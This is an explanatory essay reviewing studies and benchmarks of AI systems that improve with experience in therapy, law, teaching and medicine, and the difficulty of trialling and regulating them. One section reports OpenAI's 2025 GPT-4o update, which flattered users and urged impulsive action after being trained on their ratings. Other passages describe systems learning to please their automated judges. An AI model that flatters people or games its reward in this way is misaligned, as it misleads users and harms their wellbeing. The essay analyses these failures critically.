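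The system could use quicker signals, such as a weekly questionnaire or whether clients come back, but these are less closely tied to recovery, since a client may stop coming because the therapy has worked. Teachers may also have to wait until the summer for exam results, which depend on parents and other teachers too. Mathematics teachers gain only about 0.08 standard deviations over their first five years, and a trial would need 2,450 pupils in each group to detect an improvement of that size.

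A lawyer gets a clear verdict but can't try the same case again with a different opening argument. In the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel thinks being unable to repeat an attempt is a major obstacle for AI. Companies have made fast progress in programming, where software can check the result. Software can also check whether an AI ordered the right item from a website, yet progress there has been slow. Patel's explanation is that fast progress requires a domain to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a programming agent can attempt the same problem at once, each with an identical copy of the files, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

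Developers can get round this by building imitation websites, but they can't do the same for a court case, an election or a new business, where results take months or years and nobody can rerun events to see which decision mattered. Patel concludes that AI will have to learn from small amounts of messy experience, as people do.

Reruns help so much because they remove the differences between cases. Suppose 90% of the variation in results came from differences between clients. If both copies could treat each client from the same starting point, a trial could detect a gain of 0.1 with about 157 clients. If the copies treated different clients, the trial would need 1,568 for each copy.

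A law firm that defends tenants in thousands of similar eviction cases a year can learn what works without rerunning any of them, by randomly assigning one of two arguments to each case and comparing the results. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for rare or one-off work, such as a constitutional appeal, than for routine work. He also leaves open whether practice on enough checkable tasks would teach a model to learn quickly from scarce experience. AI companies are betting that it would, and if they are right, a system might not need thousands of practice cases to become good at law.

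### When clients like a worse system

Using clients' immediate reports of satisfaction in place of slower feedback can go badly, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, though it called this an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term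 feedback".

The new model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before release, and users in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because users approved of it. The A/B test probably measured users' approval correctly, but approval was the wrong thing to measure. A trial of an AI therapist would have the same flaw if its outcome measure were client satisfaction, even with thousands of clients, random assignment and blind judges.

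For example, a client who is angry with her sister may leave happier if the therapist agrees that the sister is impossible. A therapist that learned from the client's rating would agree more readily next time, and its score would rise while its clients lost touch with their families. Symptom questionnaires are better than ratings, but flattered clients may also say they feel well. The clinic should add measures that flattery affects less, such as whether clients have returned to work or how well they seem to an independent interviewer.

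Some users may also mislead a learning system on purpose. Transformer warns that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. A trial with cooperative volunteers would not reveal this weakness.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

Existing tests avoid most of these difficulties by using short tasks with quick, clear results. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently a system learns something new, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence. A player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to explore it, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This standard is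 fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write during a game. OpenAI's software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. When both setups used maximum reasoning effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With OpenAI's software, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

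TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software even when its reasoning effort was set to none. It also warns against comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard setup, a comparison TNW had published itself.

Astra's lower score allows a fair comparison between companies, while the higher one is closer to what a customer would get, because a clinic would let an AI therapist keep its reasoning between messages. The 36-point gap also shows how easily a tester could mistake a difference in setup for a difference in learning. In a trial, the learning and frozen copies must therefore run on the same software and differ only in what they retain from one client to the next.

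The test covers learning within a game, which is much less than improving in a profession. Each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize considers Astra's result a milestone but doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

### Learning over a stream of tasks

Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to the trial because they give an agent a series of related tasks and compare it with a copy that starts afresh on each one. Both copies attempt the same tasks, so the comparison has most of the advantage of a rerun. The agents also get useful feedback almost immediately.

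Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, score an agent by how much its memory helps. Their measure is:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its gain is 25%. In one of the six kinds of task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

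The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context window, gained 25.4% and beat systems with specially designed memories. ACE, the note-keeping system described earlier, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Systems often repeated an early mistake even after being told that their answers were wrong. ACE lost almost all of its advantage when conditions changed, although it improved again with practice in the new conditions.

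Asawa and colleagues excluded tasks where the signs of improvement are too faint or noisy for an agent to learn from in the time available. This is sensible for a test that has to finish, but it would probably exclude therapy, so a high gain on the benchmark is little evidence of how an agent would cope with the kind of feedback a therapist gets.

Another benchmark, *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes two domains that are closer to the professions, law and healthcare. It gave three models 100 tasks in each of five domains. After each task, the model received feedback and could write reusable instructions for itself. Models did better working through the tasks in order than starting afresh in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, or 13 if tasks without a valid answer also count.

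On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.3-Codex improved slightly in law, from 0.59 to 0.63, and much more in healthcare, from 0.38 to 0.61. In healthcare, its score on questions with one exact answer rose from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of that gain may reflect learning how answers had to be written for the test, but its score on longer answers also rose, from 0.40 to 0.52. The instructions that the models wrote for themselves added almost nothing on average. In the three domains where Guan and colleagues checked, two models did about as well when they just kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context.

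Experience can also make an agent faster without improving its final results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of small research problems, such as forecasting electricity use, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that didn't by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Sonnet 4.6 gave substantially better final answers with memory than without it. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

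Qin and colleagues also included a control that works like a placebo. On the electricity problems, some agents received notes from earlier problems of the same kind, some received notes from unrelated problems, and others received none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final answers by similar amounts. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having any notes to read, perhaps because they remind an agent to check its work. To find out whether its AI therapist had learned about therapy, a clinic could add a third copy with notes from another job, such as customer service at a bank, though this would require 50% more clients.

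*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic work of these benchmarks, with linked assignments from 89 professional roles. But it lacks the most important comparison, a matched run in which the agent's memory is reset before each task. The paper says this run would be needed to measure what knowledge from earlier tasks contributes. Agents did better in 16 of 17 setups when they received feedback on a failed assignment and could try once more, and the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt can help even an agent that learns nothing.

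The paper also ranks learning ability in five tiers. At the lowest, people set the rules for what an agent learns and when. At the second, the agent decides this within one kind of work. At the third, it can also learn in unfamiliar fields without people designing a new procedure, which is close to what the move to an unrelated role would test. The paper places current agents at the first tier, with signs of the second, but bases this judgement on how the products work rather than on exam results.

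### Approving a system that keeps changing

Any system that learns in use is hard for regulators to approve, because it soon differs from the version they tested. If 100 clinics each have their own learning copy, there may be 100 different systems within months.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial answer for medical devices, which would probably include software sold as a treatment for depression. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

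Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the plan must also state whether software will make the changes automatically or a person will be involved, and whether the changes will be the same everywhere or differ between clinics or patients. The National Law Review notes that automatic changes include "continuous learning", so the guidance allows for a system that learns in use. As of November 2024, however, the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had authorised plans for other AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive.

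Self-directed improvement is hard to include in such a plan, because the manufacturer has to describe in advance changes that the system is supposed to come up with itself. A plan could perhaps set limits instead. The AI therapist might be free to change the order of its questions or the length of its sessions, as long as each new version passed a fixed set of tests. If it worked out that some clients needed a different kind of treatment, the manufacturer would probably have to apply again, so the changes that most clearly show learning would be the hardest to get approved.

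Checking every change with real clients isn't realistic either. A clinic that needs 63 weeks of intake to detect a gain of 0.1 would need about as many clients to detect a loss of the same size, so it can't check a system that changes every night. In the snapshot design, the system can learn continuously in the background, but clients see only the latest version that has passed its tests. This slows improvement, but the regulator can at least say which version it approved.

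Illinois is stricter and limits what AI may do in therapy. In August 2025 the governor signed a law that bars anyone from using AI for therapeutic decision-making, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) from IDFPR, the state's professional regulator. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, is meant to ensure that qualified or licensed professionals deliver therapy, and to protect people from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Licensed therapists may still use AI for certain purposes, according to the synopsis of the original bill, Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025).

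An AI therapist therefore couldn't lawfully treat clients on its own in Illinois, however well it did in tests. The restriction is a defensible precaution while the evidence is thin, but the trial would have to take place somewhere else. An Illinois clinic could have a licensed therapist make every decision with the AI's help, but it would then measure how well the two improved together.

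## What systems built to improve at law, therapy and teaching have shown

Nobody appears to have published a trial that follows a learning AI therapist, lawyer or teacher through real cases and compares it with a copy that doesn't learn. Researchers have let such systems practise on simulated clients, court cases and patients, and most of the systems improved. In the one study that compared new cases with cases already seen, the improvement was much smaller on the new ones. Trials with real people have measured how well AI therapists and tutors perform, but not whether they improve with experience.

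### Law: practice in a simulated court

*AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a court in which copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the judge, the clerk, the two parties and their lawyers. The 1,000 civil cases come from courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The lawyers, who change sides from case to case, start with only the complaint and the defence, argue the case and hear the judge's verdict. The model's weights stay fixed, but after each hearing each lawyer reviews it and adds to three sets of notes: on the relevant laws, on ways of arguing (including anything the opponent did well) and on the case itself.

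On a test of 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, the original model got 65 right and the model with notes from 1,000 cases got 80. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, got 82. But the original model got 72 when it could look things up in the case database, so almost half of the gain required no reflection on past hearings. The remaining gain of eight questions could be due to chance on such a short test. Progress also slowed as the number of cases grew. When practising lawyers compared arguments in 40 cases, the 1,000-case version beat the 200-case version on professional knowledge 80% of the time, but beat the 500-case version only 52.5% of the time.

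GPT-4o-mini argued both sides, decided who had won and drew the lessons, so the AI lawyers may partly have learned what persuades that model. Human lawyers preferred the experienced version to GPT-4o on professional knowledge in 75% of comparisons, which suggests that the AI lawyers also learned something else.

Later systems draw their lessons from different sources. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), lawyers argue against each other, receive a score with advice, and revise their arguments. *LegalWorld* (2026) includes a small experiment in which a lawyer writes a rule after each simulated case and keeps it only if it states when it applies and what to do differently. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), Geng and Liu use failures on scored legal work to revise an agent's instructions, tools and reference material.

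The agent in *When Rules Learn* (2026) directs more of its own improvement than most. It invents rules for rewording searches for similar cases, plans experiments to test the rules and drops those that don't work. However, finding similar cases is only one part of a lawyer's work.

*Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the job with TALA, a system that gives legal advice, drafts documents and takes part in simulated trials. TALA stores a short lesson after each case. When a similar case comes up, it rewrites the lesson to fit the new facts, because two thefts, for example, may involve quite different evidence. When the store is full, it merges the two most similar lessons. With the small model Qwen3-8B, TALA raised the score for drafting complaints from 58.1 to 75.5 and for legal consultations from 26.7 to 36.5.

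These gains don't all come from experience. TALA also checks each action against a list of requirements that the researchers wrote for each role, and makes the agent revise anything that fails. The scores combine both effects. They are also averages over all the cases, so they don't show whether later cases went better than earlier ones.

### Therapy: counsellors that learn from their sessions

*PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling system of the same name that practises on simulated clients. It holds each session eight times from the same starting point, which it couldn't do with a real client. A language model scores the eight attempts, and the system extracts a technique from the best one. It adds the technique to a library or merges it with an existing, similar technique, and later trains its weights on the best sessions.

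In each of five schools of therapy, the researchers used 120 client profiles to train PsychAgent and 20 to test it. It beat every system they compared it with. Removing the part that extracts techniques lowered its four main scores, which ranged from 5.92 to 8.24, by 0.30 to 0.39. Two people who rated 522 sets of dialogues also preferred it, giving it average marks of 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5, against 3.9 and 4.0 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-Max.

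PsychAgent's automatic scores are weaker evidence than its human ratings, because its training reward was based on the same set of measures as the test. It could therefore have learned to score well with that kind of judge. The human raters compared PsychAgent with other systems, not with its own earlier versions, so their ratings don't measure how quickly it improved.

PsyEvo is closer to the therapist in the original example because it learns while it treats its clients. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyEvo*, gave it two ways to learn. The first concerns one client at a time. For each counselling skill in each kind of situation, the system estimates how much better or worse than usual the skill works with this client:

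m = n × d / (4 + n)

Here n is how often the system has used the skill with the client in that situation, d is the average amount by which the results beat expectations, and m is the resulting estimate. If a skill beats expectations by 0.5 once, the estimate rises only to 0.1, but after 16 such results it reaches 0.4. The 4 in the formula stops the counsellor from changing its approach after one good session.

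The second way carries lessons from one client to another. PsyEvo's model drafts several replies at each turn and compares them in pairs. It compares each pair in both orders and discards any preference that changes with the order. After every five sessions, if there are enough reliable preferences, software uses them to train a small set of extra weights shared across all clients.

In tests with 100 simulated clients and up to 20 sessions each, PsyEvo scored 7.68 overall, compared with 7.51 when its shared weights didn't change and 7.03 for the plain model. A separate model did the scoring, and PsyEvo scored highest in all three runs. The gain from updating the shared weights was mostly on measures specific to each kind of therapy. On the general client measures, which include mood and the relationship with the counsellor, PsyEvo scored 6.47, slightly below the 6.54 for the version with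 fixed weights.

No one told PsyEvo what to change during these runs, so it comes closer to self-direction than the systems that receive the right answers. But, like the spam filter, it can make only the kinds of changes its engineers planned, and it selects replies by its own preferences without working out why a client isn't recovering. Yan and colleagues also point out that they scored it on the same group of clients it learned from, so they haven't shown that the shared lessons would help new clients.

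### Teaching: adapting to a pupil and learning to teach

A tutor can adapt to each pupil without becoming a better tutor, and most work on AI tutoring concerns adaptation. *AdaTutor* (2026) presents a tutor that chooses its teaching strategy based on the pupil's work and the conversation so far. The researchers tried feedback using different strategies at the same point in a session, then trained the tutor on the most successful feedback.

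In one test, a simulated pupil's accuracy on 300 new mathematics problems rose from 5.0% to 67.7% after relevant feedback. This measures the pupil's progress, not the tutor's. The pupil was also a model whose weights stayed fixed while a description of what it knew was updated, which is not how real pupils learn.

*AgentTutor* (2026) describes a design that could help a system improve at teaching. The system sets practice tasks to check whether its strategy worked, and stores its teaching experiences to guide later decisions. To show that the system improves, a tester would still have to find that later pupils learned more because of those stored experiences.

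Tests of teaching can miss this if they only grade the lesson. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) therefore separates the quality of each reply, the quality of the whole conversation and the change in the learner. It measures that change by having a fixed model that has failed a question read the tutoring conversation and try a different question on the same idea. The check is sensible, but it doesn't count towards the main score, and the learner is again a language model.

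### Medicine: what happens on new cases

Medicine has the longest runs of practice. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated hospital in which software picks a disease and invents a patient with suitable symptoms and test results. The doctor agents have fixed weights but keep records of the cases they get right. After a mistake, an agent compares its decision with the correct one, writes a rule and tries the same patient again. It keeps the rule if its new decision is correct.

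After treating 50,000 patients, the respiratory doctor was much better at diagnosing new ones. Its accuracy started at about 66%, and most of the improvement came in the first 10,000 cases. In cardiology, accuracy on rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%.

Part of this success comes from the feedback. The software assigns each disease, so the right answer is always available, just as the result of a finished chess game is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human doctors often don't find out whether their treatment worked. The check on new rules is also easy to pass, because the AI doctor has already been given the answer to the case it retries.

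The doctors also improved on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions from outside the simulation. Li and colleagues describe this as an evaluation in the real world, though no patient was involved. *OpenHospital* (2026), a later simulation, reports a smaller gain in diagnostic accuracy, from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of patients.

*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, because it separates old cases from new ones. An AI doctor worked through 500 simulated cases three times and kept its notes throughout. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.246 without notes. With notes, it was 0.261 on the first pass, 0.377 on the second and 0.430 on the third. The notes added only 0.015 while the cases were new, and most of the improvement came when the AI doctor saw the same cases again.

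The doctor then saw 200 cases from outside the original set. It scored 0.385 with its notes and 0.335 without them, and the share of fully correct diagnoses rose from 26.0% to 29.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of measures. Two of the seven measures did improve significantly. These were the number of steps per case, which fell by about one, and a combined measure that rewards good results and penalises wasted steps and tests. After later learning, the doctor's scores on earlier cases fell by less than 0.01.

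However, a separate model with access to the correct diagnosis scored each case and wrote the doctor's lessons, so that model, rather than the doctor, identified most of the faults.

### Trials with real people

The trial that tested something closest to the AI therapist used Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, who either used Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer.

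That is a large effect, but a waiting list is easy to beat. Some of the benefit may have come from regular attention of any kind. The trial also can't show whether the hundredth user got better help than the first.

In teaching, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for tutoring, with 165 pupils on the British mathematics platform Eedi. Researchers randomly assigned pupils to receive fixed hints or chat with a tutor, either a person or LearnLM under supervision. Seventeen human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and sent about three-quarters with almost no changes. Pupils tutored by LearnLM then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those tutored by a human alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and its result reflects the combined work of LearnLM and its supervisors.

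Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, gives human tutors suggestions for what to say while they teach. Its trial covered about 900 tutors, who could reject any suggestion, and 1,800 pupils. According to *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic if their tutor had access to the system, which costs about $20 per tutor a year. A rough estimate of a full year's effect on test scores is 0.024 standard deviations.

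In a 2025 experiment led by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, 127 law students worked on six realistic legal assignments using OpenAI's o1-preview, a specialised legal tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools made students more productive on five of the six assignments, but o1-preview also introduced some invented material. There were no clients, and the students decided what to hand in.

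### How the studies compare

The table shows how the main studies score against the conditions for self-directed improvement in a role. "With and without" means the researchers compared a system to a version without the learning component, but didn't isolate how the system's performance changed over time.

| Study | People or simulation | Level or slope | Who chose the changes | Several rounds | Old skills retested | Unrelated role tested |
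|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCourt | Simulation | Slope | System | Yes | No | No |
| TALA | Simulation | Level, with and without | System, with requirements from its makers | Yes | No | No |
| PsychAgent | Simulation | Level, with and without | System, within its makers' training procedure | Yes | No | No |
| PsyEvo | Simulation | Level, with and without | System, within its makers' training procedure | Yes | No | No |
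| AdaTutor | Simulation | Level | Makers | No | No | No |
| Agent Hospital | Simulation | Slope | System, given the right answers | Yes | No | No |
| MedEvoEval | Simulation | Slope | Separate model with the right answers | Yes | Yes, slight loss | No |
| Therabot | People | Level | Makers | No | No | No |
| LearnLM | People | Level | Makers | No | No | No |
| Tutor CoPilot | People | Level | Makers | No | No | No |
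| Legal work | People, but no clients | Level | Makers | No | No | No |

The last column contains no "yes". None of these studies tested a system on law after it had learned therapy, or on teaching after it had learned medicine, so they provide no evidence on the transfer condition. Only Zhang retested old skills. No study both involved real people and measured slope, and testing the claim about the mediocre therapist requires both.

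### Whether practice on simulated clients helps real ones

Simulated practice can teach something useful outside the simulation. AgentCourt's lawyers impressed human lawyers, and Agent Hospital's doctors got better at exam questions that weren't written for it. But neither result involves a client's or patient's recovery, and the survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) warns that success in simulated cases "does not establish clinical validity".

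Simulated people also don't behave exactly like real ones. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) compares them with standardised patients, the people who play patients in medical training, and finds that the simulated ones sometimes respond badly to unfamiliar questions. A simulated client might admit to heavy drinking as soon as the therapist asks. An AI therapist that had practised only on such clients would learn that asking once is enough, even though a real client might lie about it for months.

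The judge matters as much as the client. Suppose that both the judge's scores and the real benefits of sessions follow a bell curve. The best of eight attempts then scores, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the real benefit of choosing it is:

real gain = r × 1.42

Here r is the correlation between the judge's score and the benefit to a real client, and the gain is in standard deviations of that benefit. If r is 0.3, the gain is 0.43. If r is zero, choosing the best attempt produces no gain, and if the judge gives high scores to flattery that harms clients, r is negative and the system gets worse with practice. PsychAgent's human raters agreed fairly well with a model that rated the same dialogues, but both the raters and the model were judging transcripts. Nobody has measured r for clients' recovery in these systems.

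### Whether the systems can't do it or nobody has checked

We can infer little about systems' ability at therapy from the lack of a positive result with real clients. The trial would be so long and so hard to get approved that we would probably have no such result even if a system could pass.

The simulations are a fairer test of ability, and their results are mixed. Agent Hospital's doctors improved greatly on new patients, but they received perfect feedback, and the same software generated every patient. Zhang's doctor improved only slightly on new cases. This fits the customer-service experiment at the simulated bank, where lessons helped only when the same tasks came back. The systems seem weakest at applying what they have learned to new cases, which a therapist must do with every new client.

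Most of these systems use old or small models, though. Agent Hospital's doctors started from GPT-3.5, and Zhang's learning doctor was Qwen-Turbo. In a separate comparison without memory, Qwen-Turbo scored 0.304 and the stronger GLM-5 scored 0.622. A better model might draw better lessons from the same cases, but it might also have less left to learn, so we can't infer much from the small gains of weak models about what GPT-6 Astra would do in the same experiment.

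The difficulty of running trials is a less convincing explanation in teaching. A tutoring platform can see within minutes whether a pupil solves the next problem, and human tutors can check the messages, as they did for LearnLM. Within two school terms, a platform could compare a copy of its tutor that keeps learning with a frozen copy. To detect a difference as large as the one between 60.7% and 66.2%, it would need about 1,200 pupils for each copy if each pupil answered one problem. The total is only a third more than the number of pupils in the Tutor CoPilot trial.
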